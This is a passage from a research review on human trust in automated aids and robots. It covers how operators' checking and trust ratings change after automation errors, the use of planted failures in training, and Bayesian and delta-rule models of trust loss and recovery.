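| Misses | 73% → 13% | 74% → 45% |

People kept checking most in the situations where the system had made errors. After false alarms, most people still checked alarms half an hour later. After misses, they almost stopped checking alarms, but nearly half still looked outside when the system was silent. These checks during silence faded faster than alarm checks did after false alarms, as we would expect if a prompt helps to keep the habit going. People guarding against misses have to look without the prompt of an alarm, and there were three times as many quiet intervals as intervals with an alarm.

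Participants in the misses group met their one false alarm two minutes before the second half-hour began, which may explain why their alarm checking started that period so high. The fitted line for alarm checking ended the first half-hour at about 55 percent, and the next line started at 73 percent before falling steeply. If the unexpected error caused this jump, its effect faded within half an hour. However, the jump amounts to about two people out of ten.

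Older adults kept checking alarms at a high rate throughout the faultless half-hour, even though they rated both their trust in the system and its reliability higher than younger adults did. The spacecraft students also kept checking a system they said they trusted. Sanchez suggests that older adults may take longer to work out which kinds of error a system makes.

The experiment also suggests that what people think caused an error may affect how long they keep checking. Twenty younger men who had operated farm vehicles did the task with errors spread throughout the hour. Among those who encountered misses, at least 70 percent kept checking alarms, although the alarms were correct until almost the end. Younger adults without farm experience checked such alarms less and less. Sanchez proposes that farmers may read any error as a sign of permanent damage, because the machines they know seldom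 fail for any other reason, or that they may regard collisions as more serious. If a fault is permanent, it makes sense to keep checking. But Sanchez did not ask the farmers what they believed, so this remains a guess.

### Taking back control of a robot

Operators who lose confidence in a machine can sometimes take over from it as well as check it more often. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) put people in charge of a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable for part of the task. Participants could switch between this mode and one in which they shared control with the robot. The drops in reliability affected how often they switched and when.

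Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, looked more closely at the switches in the same experiment, in which people drove a real robot through a slalom course. After each wrong turn, a recorded message announced the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. Only 39 of the 400 switches followed one of these messages, fewer than we would expect if people were reacting directly to failures. People switched 125 times when the unreliable stretch came early, 181 times when it came in the middle and 94 times when it came late.

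These counts include switches both into and out of autonomy, and they don't show how long anyone stayed in shared control after a failure. They do suggest that taking over was not simply a response to the latest mistake. The analysis by Desai and colleagues supports this, since participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

Kaniarasu and colleagues found that, among the people who did switch after a warning, those who had accumulated more warnings before switching trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but used full autonomy for more of the run (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures may no longer be able to tell the robot's mistakes from their own and so settle for the easier mode. A simpler possibility is that people who stayed in autonomous mode longer had more time to collect warnings before they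 switched.

The researchers made the task demanding enough that participants needed autonomy to finish in time and keep up with a second task. Under that workload, a person can distrust the machine and still hand control back to it soon after a failure, so a short spell of manual control doesn't show that trust has returned.

### Can planted failures keep people checking?

If real failures are rare and the caution they cause wears off, an organisation can create failures deliberately, most simply during training. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, engineering students first practised finding and repairing faults by hand for four hours. On another day they trained with the diagnostic aid for three periods of 20 minutes. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.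 The experimenter had them write down every fault and told them after each period how well they had done, which ensured that they knew what the aid had missed.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail, 80 percent did not respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced such failures in training.

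The advantage disappeared three faults later, at the next fault the automation missed. In the group that had seen two failures in training, 18 percent again failed to respond, but in the other group the share had fallen to 22 percent. Most of the other group had presumably found out about the tenth fault when the readings went far out of range. They may therefore have learned about as much from one failure during the work as the trained group had from two in training, although each group had only about ten people. This suggests that including failures in training mainly helps operators respond to the first real one.

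The benefit was also limited to the kind of failure that students had practised. The aid misdiagnosed the last of the 14 faults, and 74 percent of all students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Before that, students who had experienced faults that the aid missed had verified its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and the average student had opened about 60 percent of the readings needed to verify them. Bahner and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which the planted failures were wrong diagnoses. Students in that experiment checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid reported no fault.

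Bahner and colleagues see this selectivity as a good sign, because operators should not distrust a whole system when one of its functions is weak. But it means that a training programme has to include every kind of failure it is meant to guard against. Across Sanchez's two farm-vehicle experiments, participants caught 54 percent of the errors of the kind they were used to. Only 17 of 140 people (12 percent) caught the single error of the opposite kind, which came last, because the ten earlier errors had taught them to look elsewhere.

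Few researchers have followed the effects of training beyond a single day, but one experiment left a week between training and a three-hour test. Each participant had trained with an aid that either worked properly, tended to give wrong diagnoses, or tended to overlook faults. Those who had trained with the aid that overlooked faults were very prone to follow wrong diagnoses in the test, which agrees with the selectivity that Bahner and colleagues found. The training had also left the groups with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test.

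*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to miss what the aid has missed. This is compatible with the training experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 11 or so students who had practised with overlooked faults still failed to respond to the next one, but a drop in misses from 80 to 18 percent is worthwhile. The larger doubt is whether this improvement would last through months of work with an aid that almost never fails.

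Reminders during the work could avoid that problem because the organisation can repeat them. In airport baggage screening, for example, software inserts images of weapons or other threats into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the item was a test. This addresses two of the difficulties that operators of automation face, because it makes rare events more frequent and gives people feedback about the ones they miss. However, the method was designed for screeners who search for threats themselves, not for operators who must catch the failures of an automated aid.

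If a diagnostic aid is wrong once in 10,000 diagnoses and an operator handles 50 a day, real errors will come about 200 working days apart, which is far longer than any of these experiments followed anyone. If the organisation plants one wrong diagnosis a week, the operator meets an error about once in every 250 diagnoses, and a supervisor learns each week whether the operator caught it. The operator would have to be unable to tell planted errors from real ones except by careful checking, and the tests would have to include overlooked faults as well as wrong diagnoses. Planted errors would also have to be harmless if missed, so the software would need to block the wrong repair before it reached the equipment.

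## How far does trust fall, and how long does it take to return?

Operators' checking and trust return to normal at different speeds, so how long operators keep checking more than usual is a poor guide to how long their distrust lasts. Repeated trust ratings are a better guide, but the results vary widely. In some experiments trust came back after one or two successes, and in one it was still falling after 300 trials.

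### A pump fault in a pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which they could leave to automatic controllers or operate by hand. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that each person completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten of them for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump developed a fault and no longer delivered what the operator had asked for. Trust dropped when faults occurred and recovered soon afterwards.

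Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its fitted numbers, which simplify to:

trust now = 0.570 × trust one trial ago + 0.062 × output now − 0.013 × output one trial ago − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault one trial ago

Output is a percentage of the best the plant could achieve. The fault is coded from 1 to 4, for average pump errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent. We can take it as 0 when the pump works properly. The full equation also has a random term for everything else that affects a person's rating.

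The first term makes trust change slowly, because 57 percent of the previous rating carries over into the next one. The rest depends on the plant's recent behaviour. If output stays at 80 percent and nothing goes wrong, trust settles at about 9.1. Output depends on the operator as well as the machine, so by this equation an operator who runs the plant badly will also trust the automation less.

The two terms for the previous trial have the opposite sign to their counterparts for the current trial, which limits how much of a single bad trial carries over. If the largest fault lasts for one trial and output does not change, trust falls by 0.740 × 4 = 2.96 points. On the next trial, the first term carries over 1.69 points of that loss, but the last term adds back 1.18, leaving trust about 0.5 points down. The table shows how far trust remains below 9.1 in this case and two others.

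| | Trial with the fault | 1 trial later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later | 5 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fault for one trial, output unchanged | 2.96 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The same, with output 20 points lower on that trial | 4.20 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Largest fault continues, output unchanged | 2.96 | 3.46 | 3.75 | 3.91 | 4.01 | 4.06 |

After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns on the first good trial and nearly all of it within five. Inertia matters more when the fault continues, because trust takes several trials to fall to its new level and the operator trusts the pump too much at first.

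These falls are calculated from the equation and describe an average response, so they are a poor guide to how far any one person's rating fell. The complete recovery is also partly a result of the equation's form. In a linear equation of this kind, the effect of any temporary fault shrinks towards zero, so the equation cannot represent permanent damage. It also cannot represent a second fault that lowers trust less than an identical first one. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation comes with no explanation of why trust should be a linear combination of these quantities, and that it may apply only to this experiment. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent model, in which people can respond differently to good and bad performance and hear from the system only occasionally.

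The equation goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, as Moray explained to Raeth and Reising. The previous trust rating already contains the effects of older faults, so the one-trial limit doesn't mean that operators forgot them.

To predict fighter pilots' trust, Raeth and Reising used an average over many past observations instead of only the previous trial. They assumed that experienced pilots weigh the past more evenly and that inexperienced pilots react mainly to the latest events. In a simulated mission with seven faults, trust fell to 14 percent of its maximum for the inexperienced pilot and 19 percent for the experienced one, but the inexperienced pilot's trust returned to 90 percent 17 minutes sooner. No real pilots rated their trust, so the simulation is not evidence about pilots. It does show that a longer memory can make trust both harder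 to lose and slower to regain, because each new failure or success counts for less.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee's 2020 doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba, used a similar task almost three decades later. Lee reprogrammed a milk pasteurisation plant from another early experiment and had 12 students operate it. They had to get as much milk as possible through the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius, and some versions of the pump malfunctioned. Lee later repeated the task with engineering students and ran a driving experiment. Jieun Lee concludes that experience of a faultless machine can restore the trust lost through a fault. Faults had relatively small effects on trust in the pasteurisation task, so trust does not always fall steeply, even in a task much like Lee and Moray's.

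### Malfunctions and takeovers on the motorway

Ebinger and colleagues judged recovery against their drivers' initial trust. Two other driving-simulator experiments each included a group whose car did not malfunction during the main drive, which also gives an idea of how much people would have trusted the car without a failure.

In the first experiment, 31 people rode on a motorway in a car that could overtake by itself, and they played Tetris while it drove. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for half of them. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside, and the driver then took over for a short time. The second experiment was similar, and the table includes only the 24 participants who had not received a detailed explanation of malfunctions beforehand.

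| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | Next rating | Last rating of the automated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

Trust fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second, about a tenth of the scale or less. It recovered fully or almost fully after one more faultless manoeuvre. In the first experiment, ratings also fell by 0.11 points in the group without a malfunction, perhaps because the questionnaire was longer at that point, so the malfunction itself probably lowered trust by closer to half a point.

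Trust also returned to the level it would probably have reached without the malfunction. From the rating before the malfunction to the end of the drive, trust rose by 0.30 points in the first experiment's malfunction group and by 0.39 in its comparison group. In the second experiment, the gains were 0.36 and 0.24. This is better evidence of full recovery than a return to the starting level, but the groups were small. In the first experiment, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in final ratings runs from 0.4 points lower to 1.0 points higher in the malfunction group. Most of the initial fall in trust could therefore have persisted.

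The first experiment also included two takeover requests, in which the car reached a limit of its design and handed control back to the driver. The car is working as intended when this happens, so the request is not an automation failure, but it reminds the driver that the car cannot do everything. Average trust across the two groups fell from 5.52 to 5.28 at the first request and was back at 5.52 by the next rating. At the second request, near the end, trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47, then to 5.27 after the car resumed driving. Participants gave only that one rating after the car resumed driving, on a longer version of the questionnaire, so we don't know whether trust would have returned later.

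### An aid that improved while trust fell

By contrast, trust fell as the aid improved in an online experiment that Holland and colleagues later followed up with the blue and orange squares. The aid gave its answer first, and participants then saw the picture for 1.2 seconds and chose a colour. For 53 people, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50 to 100 percent over six blocks of 50 trials. Their trust, rated from 0 to 100 every ten trials, declined steadily throughout and did not rise even in the last block, when the aid was always right.

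This is not a case of trust failing to return after a first failure, because the aid was never reliable. With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than chance, so participants had not built up any trust from experience that could later be restored. They also received no feedback, and the colours were split 51 to 49, so they could rarely be sure that the aid had made a mistake and probably didn't notice most of its failures.

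The researchers suggested that a very poor start had damaged trust beyond repair. They tested this with 49 new participants, whose aid began at 70 percent and was perfect from the fourth block onwards. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, which fits their explanation, though other results fit it less well.

People who began with the 70 percent aid trusted it less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted the 50 percent aid, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the worse aid had made a worse first impression. The researchers also suggested that people in the 50 percent group may have disregarded the aid from early on, but their accuracy improved as the aid did, so they must have been using at least some of its advice. The groups also differed in more than how they started. The 50 percent aid gave about 75 wrong answers over the session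 and the 70 percent aid about 30, and the 70 percent group had three perfect blocks instead of one. The researchers recruited the 70 percent group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to an aid.

Slow learning does not explain the decline either. Someone who judged the aid by its average accuracy so far would have seen that average rise after every block, from 50 percent after the first to 75 percent after the last. Their trust might have risen too slowly, but it shouldn't have kept falling unless they had started with very high expectations or could not tell how well the aid was doing.

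The lack of feedback seemed a likely cause, and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) examined it. Its 80 participants learned the right answer after every trial, while the aid's reliability either rose from 50 to 100 percent or fell from 100 to 50 percent. Trust no longer fell. It stayed flat in both groups even though reliability changed, and it was higher throughout among people who had started with the perfect aid. This difference supports the idea that early experience has a lasting influence. But feedback was not the only change, since these participants also saw the picture before the aid's answer and came from a different recruitment platform.

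Holland and colleagues had also found that trust stayed flat with the same reliability schedule and no feedback, in an experiment where participants gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. Feedback therefore cannot be the only thing that stops the decline. The three experiments are good evidence that trust can fail to rise when a poor aid becomes a good one. The steady decline appeared in only one of them and may depend on details of that version of the task.

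### Betting on a robot

A robot experiment from March 2026 also began with failure, but its participants quickly came to trust the robot. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet two dollars of their ten-dollar payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this confidence as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, giving a score from −5 to +5.

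Each of the 11 groups, of about 30 people each, watched a different first video. In five groups the robot failed, in five it failed and then succeeded within the same video, and in one it succeeded straight away. Everyone then watched two successes. People placed their first bet after seeing only a description of the task and a photograph, so the score before the failure reflects what they expected of such a robot rather than experience with it.

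The score fell by 3.40 points when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.46 when it froze. It fell less when the robot handled the wrong object: by 1.68 points when it put a marker in a mug and by 0.67 when it threw away a stapler. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos, the score rose by 0.19, but 42 percent of the people who saw that failure thought the robot had done its job. After Violette and colleagues corrected for running several tests, they had only weak evidence that these kinds of failure differ in their effect.

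After the two successes, every group's average score was above its level before the first video, so trust had fully recovered by that measure. Across all participants, 95 percent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. But people whose first video had ended in failure still averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. This 0.70-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, and it could be an underestimate because people near the maximum score of 5 had little room to go higher.

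Part of the gap, however, may exist because the lower-scoring group saw one fewer success. Everyone in the higher-scoring group had watched the robot complete the task three times, while the others had watched it do so only twice. Some people in the higher-scoring group had also seen the robot fail, but they then saw it succeed before the video ended. To separate the effect of the failure from the effect of seeing fewer successes, Violette and colleagues would have needed a group that saw two successes and nothing else.

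### What the differences come from

The table lists these results alongside those from the spacecraft simulation and the swerving car. The figures for the pasteurisation plant come from the fitted equation.

| Study | Before the failure | Size of the fall | Time until trust returned | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteurisation plant (Lee and Moray) | At least 25 trials | 3.0 points for the largest fault, on a scale of 1 to 10 | About 4 good trials | Yes, but the equation allows nothing else |
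| Spacecraft aid (Manzey and colleagues) | Short faultless practice | Sharp | Not within 15 correct diagnoses (the researchers estimate about 20) | No, not by the last rating before the second failure |
| Swerving car (Ebinger and colleagues) | Two earlier drives and about 2 minutes | 31% on average | Within about 11 minutes | Yes, to the starting level |
| Car that stopped, first experiment | Practice with one malfunction, then half a drive | 0.63 of 7 points | 1 manoeuvre | Yes, also compared with drivers who had no malfunction |
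| Car that stopped, second experiment | Faultless practice and half a drive | 0.47 of 7 points | 1 to 2 manoeuvres | Yes, also compared with drivers who had no malfunction |
| Aid improving from 50% to 100% | Nothing | Gradual decline | Not within 300 trials | No |
| Robot and bottle (Violette and colleagues) | A description and a photograph | Up to 3.4 points, on a scale of −5 to +5 | 2 successes or fewer | Yes, to the starting level, but 0.70 below other viewers |

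Some of this variation comes from how researchers measured trust. The spacecraft students saw five more correct diagnoses before they next rated the aid, so their ratings could not have shown a recovery after one or two. The table also counts an overtaking manoeuvre and a correct diagnosis as one success each, although the manoeuvre came with several minutes of faultless driving and so gave the operator more evidence.

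The bets measure something narrower than a trust rating does. A person who wants to keep their money should bet on the robot as soon as its chance of success seems better than even, so trust needs to recover only modestly before people bet on it again. The score also has no zero, so someone who moves from a hesitant bet on the robot to a hesitant bet on the coin loses two points for a small change of mind. This makes the drops in the robot's score look larger compared with the others, although it can hardly explain a drop of 3.4 points.

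The tasks also differed. The stopped car told its driver that something had gone wrong, halted safely and then worked properly again. The spacecraft aid gave no warning, and it makes sense for trust to return more slowly when a future failure would be just as hard to see. In the experiment with the improving aid, people could not easily see its successes either, and seeing successes was the main thing that restored trust in the other experiments. None of these experiments included a failure that seriously harmed the operator, so trust may take longer to recover after an accident than their results suggest.

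### Does a second failure cost less trust?

In the spacecraft simulation, trust fell less after the second wrong diagnosis than after the first, but the students' trust had not fully returned by then, so it had less room to fall. In the swerving car, trust was also rising again soon after the second swerve, but that swerve came only about two minutes after the first.

The experiments with the car that stopped at the roadside show no sign of such an effect. Everyone in the first experiment had already experienced a malfunction in practice, without being told its cause, while the drivers from the second experiment shown in the table had not. Trust still fell slightly more in the first experiment (0.63 points against 0.47), but the malfunction groups, with 16 and 11 people, were too small for this difference to mean much. For takeover requests, the order was the reverse of that in the spacecraft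 simulation, with trust falling 0.24 points after the first request and 0.39 after the second.

Some evidence suggests that a second failure lowers trust less than a first one if it comes before trust has fully returned, but there is almost no evidence about second failures that come later. To study those, researchers would have to wait until operators' trust ratings matched those of people who had seen no failure, then make the automation fail for both groups at once.

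## Is trust lost faster than it is gained, and is that a bias?

Researchers often say that trust in automation is hard to build and easy to lose. There is good evidence that one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it, which is called the asymmetry of trust. The saying also tends to imply that people overreact to failures. Whether they do depends on how much a single failure should lower their trust, and even an unbiased learner would usually lose more trust from a failure than it gained from a success.

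### Forty memory tests with an aid

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the asymmetry by having people rate their trust in an automated aid after each piece of advice. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. The aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. They were shown whether that choice was right, so they could work out whether the aid had been right. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line scored from 0 to 100.

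The aid was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, depending on the participant. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. Yang and colleagues calculated each trust adjustment by subtracting the previous rating from the current one, which gave 39 adjustments per person.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average trust adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
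| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Almost nobody abandoned an answer that the aid had just confirmed, so the two remaining combinations were too rare to analyse.

The fairest comparisons keep the person's own answers the same and change only the advice. When both of the person's answers were wrong, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and right advice raised it by 1.6, a ratio of about 2.6. When both answers were right, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and right advice raised it by 1.2, a ratio of about 3.1. Differences this large would very rarely occur by chance. In earlier experiments, including the spacecraft simulation, people experienced only one or two failures. Here, people with the least reliable aid experienced 12, so the asymmetry doesn't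 depend on failures being rare.

Trust also depended on more than the aid's accuracy. When people had chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to its answer but by 3.7 if they kept their own (p = 0.01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was wrong in both cases and only the result differed. After correct advice, the final result made no significant difference to trust (1.9 points against 1.6). The researchers suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when its advice saves them from a mistake.

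The person's own first answer also affected how much their trust changed. Correct advice raised trust more when that answer was wrong than when it was right (1.9 points against 1.2), a clear difference. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the first answer was right than when it was wrong (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues attribute both results to a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance, and conclude that people adjust their trust rationally only to a certain extent.

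These results can be explained without assuming bias. If the same pictures are hard for both people and the aid, getting a hard one right shows more skill than getting an easy one right, and failing on an easy one is more worrying. People's own answers give them a rough idea of which pictures were hard, so they would have good reason to trust the aid more when it succeeded where they had failed. The outcome effect is also open to doubt, because participants chose whether to follow the aid. Those who kept a right answer probably remembered the picture well and already suspected the advice, so they were less surprised to learn that it was wrong.

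### How an unbiased learner would react

Suppose an aid has a fixed reliability that its user does not know. The user can represent this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each reliability between 0 and 1 is. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The average, a/(a + b), is the user's best estimate of the aid's reliability, and the curve becomes narrower as a and b grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat because every reliability is equally plausible. The user adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure. This update follows from probability theory if the reliability is fixed and successes and failures come independently.

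A user who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees 19 successes reaches Beta(20, 1), an estimate of 20/21, or 0.952. One failure changes this to Beta(20, 2) and lowers the estimate by 0.043, to 20/22, or 0.909. Another success would have raised it by only 0.002. To return to 0.952, the user needs 20 more successes, for Beta(40, 2). In general, a user with Beta(a, b) needs a/b successes to undo one failure.

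The user in this example is not biased against the aid. They already expected it to succeed, so they learn more from a failure than from another success. The asymmetry would reverse for an aid they expected to fail. If their estimate were 0.2, one success would raise it four times as much as one failure would lower it.

An unbiased learner who initially expected an aid to be right 95 percent of the time would need 19 successes to undo one failure, close to the estimate of about 20 for the spacecraft students. Nobody asked the students what reliability they expected, but their slow recovery is not in itself a sign of bias. The drivers whose trust returned after a single faultless manoeuvre are harder to explain this way, because an unbiased learner recovers after one success only if they had expected the automation to work at most half the time. The drivers may have treated the manoeuvre as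 many successes, or decided that the malfunction was a one-off.

### Learning from prediction errors

The Beta learner gives old and new experience equal weight, which is sensible only if the aid never changes. A common alternative is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is what happened minus what the person expected, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. The person changes the estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate. Because the rate stays the same, recent experience always counts for more than old experience. The Beta learner in effect follows the same rule, but its learning rate is 1/(a + b + 1), which shrinks as experience accumulates.

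If the estimate is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.1, a failure produces a prediction error of −0.95 and lowers the estimate by 0.095, to 0.855. The next success produces an error of 0.145 and raises the estimate by 0.0145. After ten successes the estimate is 0.949, just below where it started, so full recovery takes 11. The fall is larger and the recovery quicker than in the Beta example, because one learning rate controls both.

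With either rule, a learner whose estimate is p loses p/(1 − p) times as much from a failure as it would gain from a success. The learning rate cancels out, so the ratio is the same for fast and slow learners. A bias against failures would mean learning at a higher rate from failures than from successes, which would raise the ratio above p/(1 − p). To detect this bias, we need to know what the person expected as well as how much their trust changed.

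### Do the trust ratings match?

Yang and colleagues did not compare their participants with an unbiased learner, but their published averages allow a rough comparison. An unbiased learner whose estimates matched the aids' true reliability would show trust losses 2.3, 4 and 9 times as large as its gains for the three aids. The observed ratios, pooled across all three groups, were about 2.6 and 3.1, which an unbiased learner would show if it estimated reliability at 72 to 76 percent. The aids were right 80 percent of the time on average, which would give a ratio of 4. The pooled figures therefore show no more asymmetry than we would expect without a bias, and perhaps less.

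However, an unbiased learner should also react very differently to the three aids, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the adjustments. The results in the table also don't fit the simplest alternative, in which trust changes in fixed steps, falling about 4.3 points after any failure and rising about 1.5 after any success.

| Aid's reliability | Loss divided by gain for an unbiased learner | Total change over 39 fixed steps | Actual trust after the last trial | First rating that fixed steps would imply |
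|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | −9 | 56.6 | 66 |
| 80% | 4 | +13 | 73.8 | 61 |
| 90% | 9 | +36 | 81.6 | 46 |

If trust changed in fixed steps, people with the best aid would have had to start with trust about 20 points lower than people with the worst one. This is unlikely, since a questionnaire before the experiment found that all three groups were about equally ready to trust machines in general. Their adjustments probably did depend on the aid's reliability, but not strongly enough for the test to detect. Yang and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and people with the 90 percent aid met only about four failures each. The calculation is approximate, partly because the published averages leave out extreme values.

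A trust rating also differs from an estimate of how often an aid is right. Someone who believes an aid is right 80 percent of the time can rate their trust at 60 because they dislike depending on machines or worry about the remaining errors. If ratings changed in exact proportion to estimates, the ratio of losses to gains would be the same for both. But if people become reluctant to raise a rating as it nears the top of the scale, gains will look smaller than the changes in belief behind them.

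The frequent ratings may also have prompted some of the small adjustments. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people could rate a simulated robot arm whenever they liked. The robot's performance and their level of trust explained little of when they chose to rate it.

### A model with separate weights for success and failure

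In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) turned the Beta learner into a model of trust ratings that allows for bias. Each person starts with their own values of a and b. A success adds a success weight to a, a failure adds a failure weight to b, and the predicted trust rating is a/(a + b), on a scale from 0 to 1. When both weights equal 1, the model is the unbiased learner described above.

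The model separates two sources of asymmetry. From its equations, the number of successes needed to undo one failure works out as:

successes needed = (a/b) × (failure weight/success weight)

The first factor is the asymmetry that an unbiased learner would also show, and the second is the extra weight the person gives to failures. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50, so recovery takes 2.5 times as many successes as it would with equal weights. If a and b add up to 100, a failure then moves trust more than a success does whenever trust is above one third. With equal weights, that threshold would be one half.

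The unequal weights also lower trust permanently. If the aid is right 80 percent of the time, trust settles at about 0.62, compared with 0.80 under equal weights.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered with a joystick and looked for threats in photographs. An automated detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, told them whether a threat was present. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated typical values of the four quantities (the starting a and b and the two weights) from the other 38 people. They adjusted these values to fit the person's first ten ratings, then updated them with one more rating every ten trials.

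Guo and Yang's model had a typical prediction error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model that infers trust from a robot's performance and the operator's behaviour. Guo and Yang had to remove some inputs from the other two models so that all three used only the drones' performance, which may have put those two at a disadvantage. Their own model probably fits better partly because each new experience changes a and b by a smaller proportion, so predicted trust settles with experience, as it did for most participants.

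The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight, but this doesn't necessarily show bias, because the weights depend heavily on where a person's ratings settle. If someone correctly believes that an aid is right 80 percent of the time but always rates their trust at about 60, the model can match those ratings only with a failure weight about 2.7 times the success weight. The same fit would result if the person really did give failures too much weight, so it is hard to tell from trust ratings alone whether someone is biased or just rates cautiously.

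### When reliability changes without warning

Asking people for a probability avoids much of this difficulty. Strickland et al. (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and then estimated the chance that its next classification would be correct. The aid's reliability shifted during the task in most conditions, and nobody told the students when. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues had reported two of these experiments in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022). They found that a period of low reliability lowered the estimates even after reliability became high again.

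In the condition with the largest drop, the aid was right 90 percent of the time for the first 40 ships, 30 percent for the next 40 and 90 percent for the last 80. Strickland et al. fitted eight models to each person's estimates and scored them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as very strong evidence. The table gives each model's score for this condition and the share of people it described best, counting only people for whom one model was clearly best.

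| Model | How a person forms the estimate | BIC above the best model | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-kernel delta rule | Runs a fast and a slow delta rule side by side | 0 | 17% |
| Delta rule | Uses one learning rate | 335 | 22% |
| "If it ain't broke" | Keeps the old estimate until it looks wrong, then uses only experience since the apparent change | 809 | 17% |
| Last or average | Recalls either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes | 1,542 | 17% |
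| One memory | Recalls a single past outcome, usually a recent one | 1,549 | 9% |
| Unchanging reliability | Counts every success and failure equally, like the Beta learner | 2,645 | 9% |
| No learning | Gives the same answer throughout, apart from random variation | 2,978 | 4% |
| Contingent sampling | Recalls what followed similar sequences of outcomes | 3,527 | 4% |

The two-kernel delta rule also performed best in six of the other seven conditions, and only one unusual participant kept it from doing so in the seventh. It has two estimates that start at the same value, a fast one with a high learning rate and a slow one with a low learning rate. Under this rule, the person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed.

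This can produce both sudden losses and quick recoveries. In the large-drop condition, the average learning rates were 0.04 and 0.31, and the average threshold was 0.29. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.86 and the fast one to 0.62. The gap is still below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 0.86. A second failure lowers the estimates to 0.83 and 0.43. The gap is now above the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 0.43. After one success, the gap falls below the threshold again and the person reports the slow estimate, now 0.84. Reported trust has fallen by more than half and almost fully recovered within three outcomes, although the person uses the same learning rates for successes and failures.

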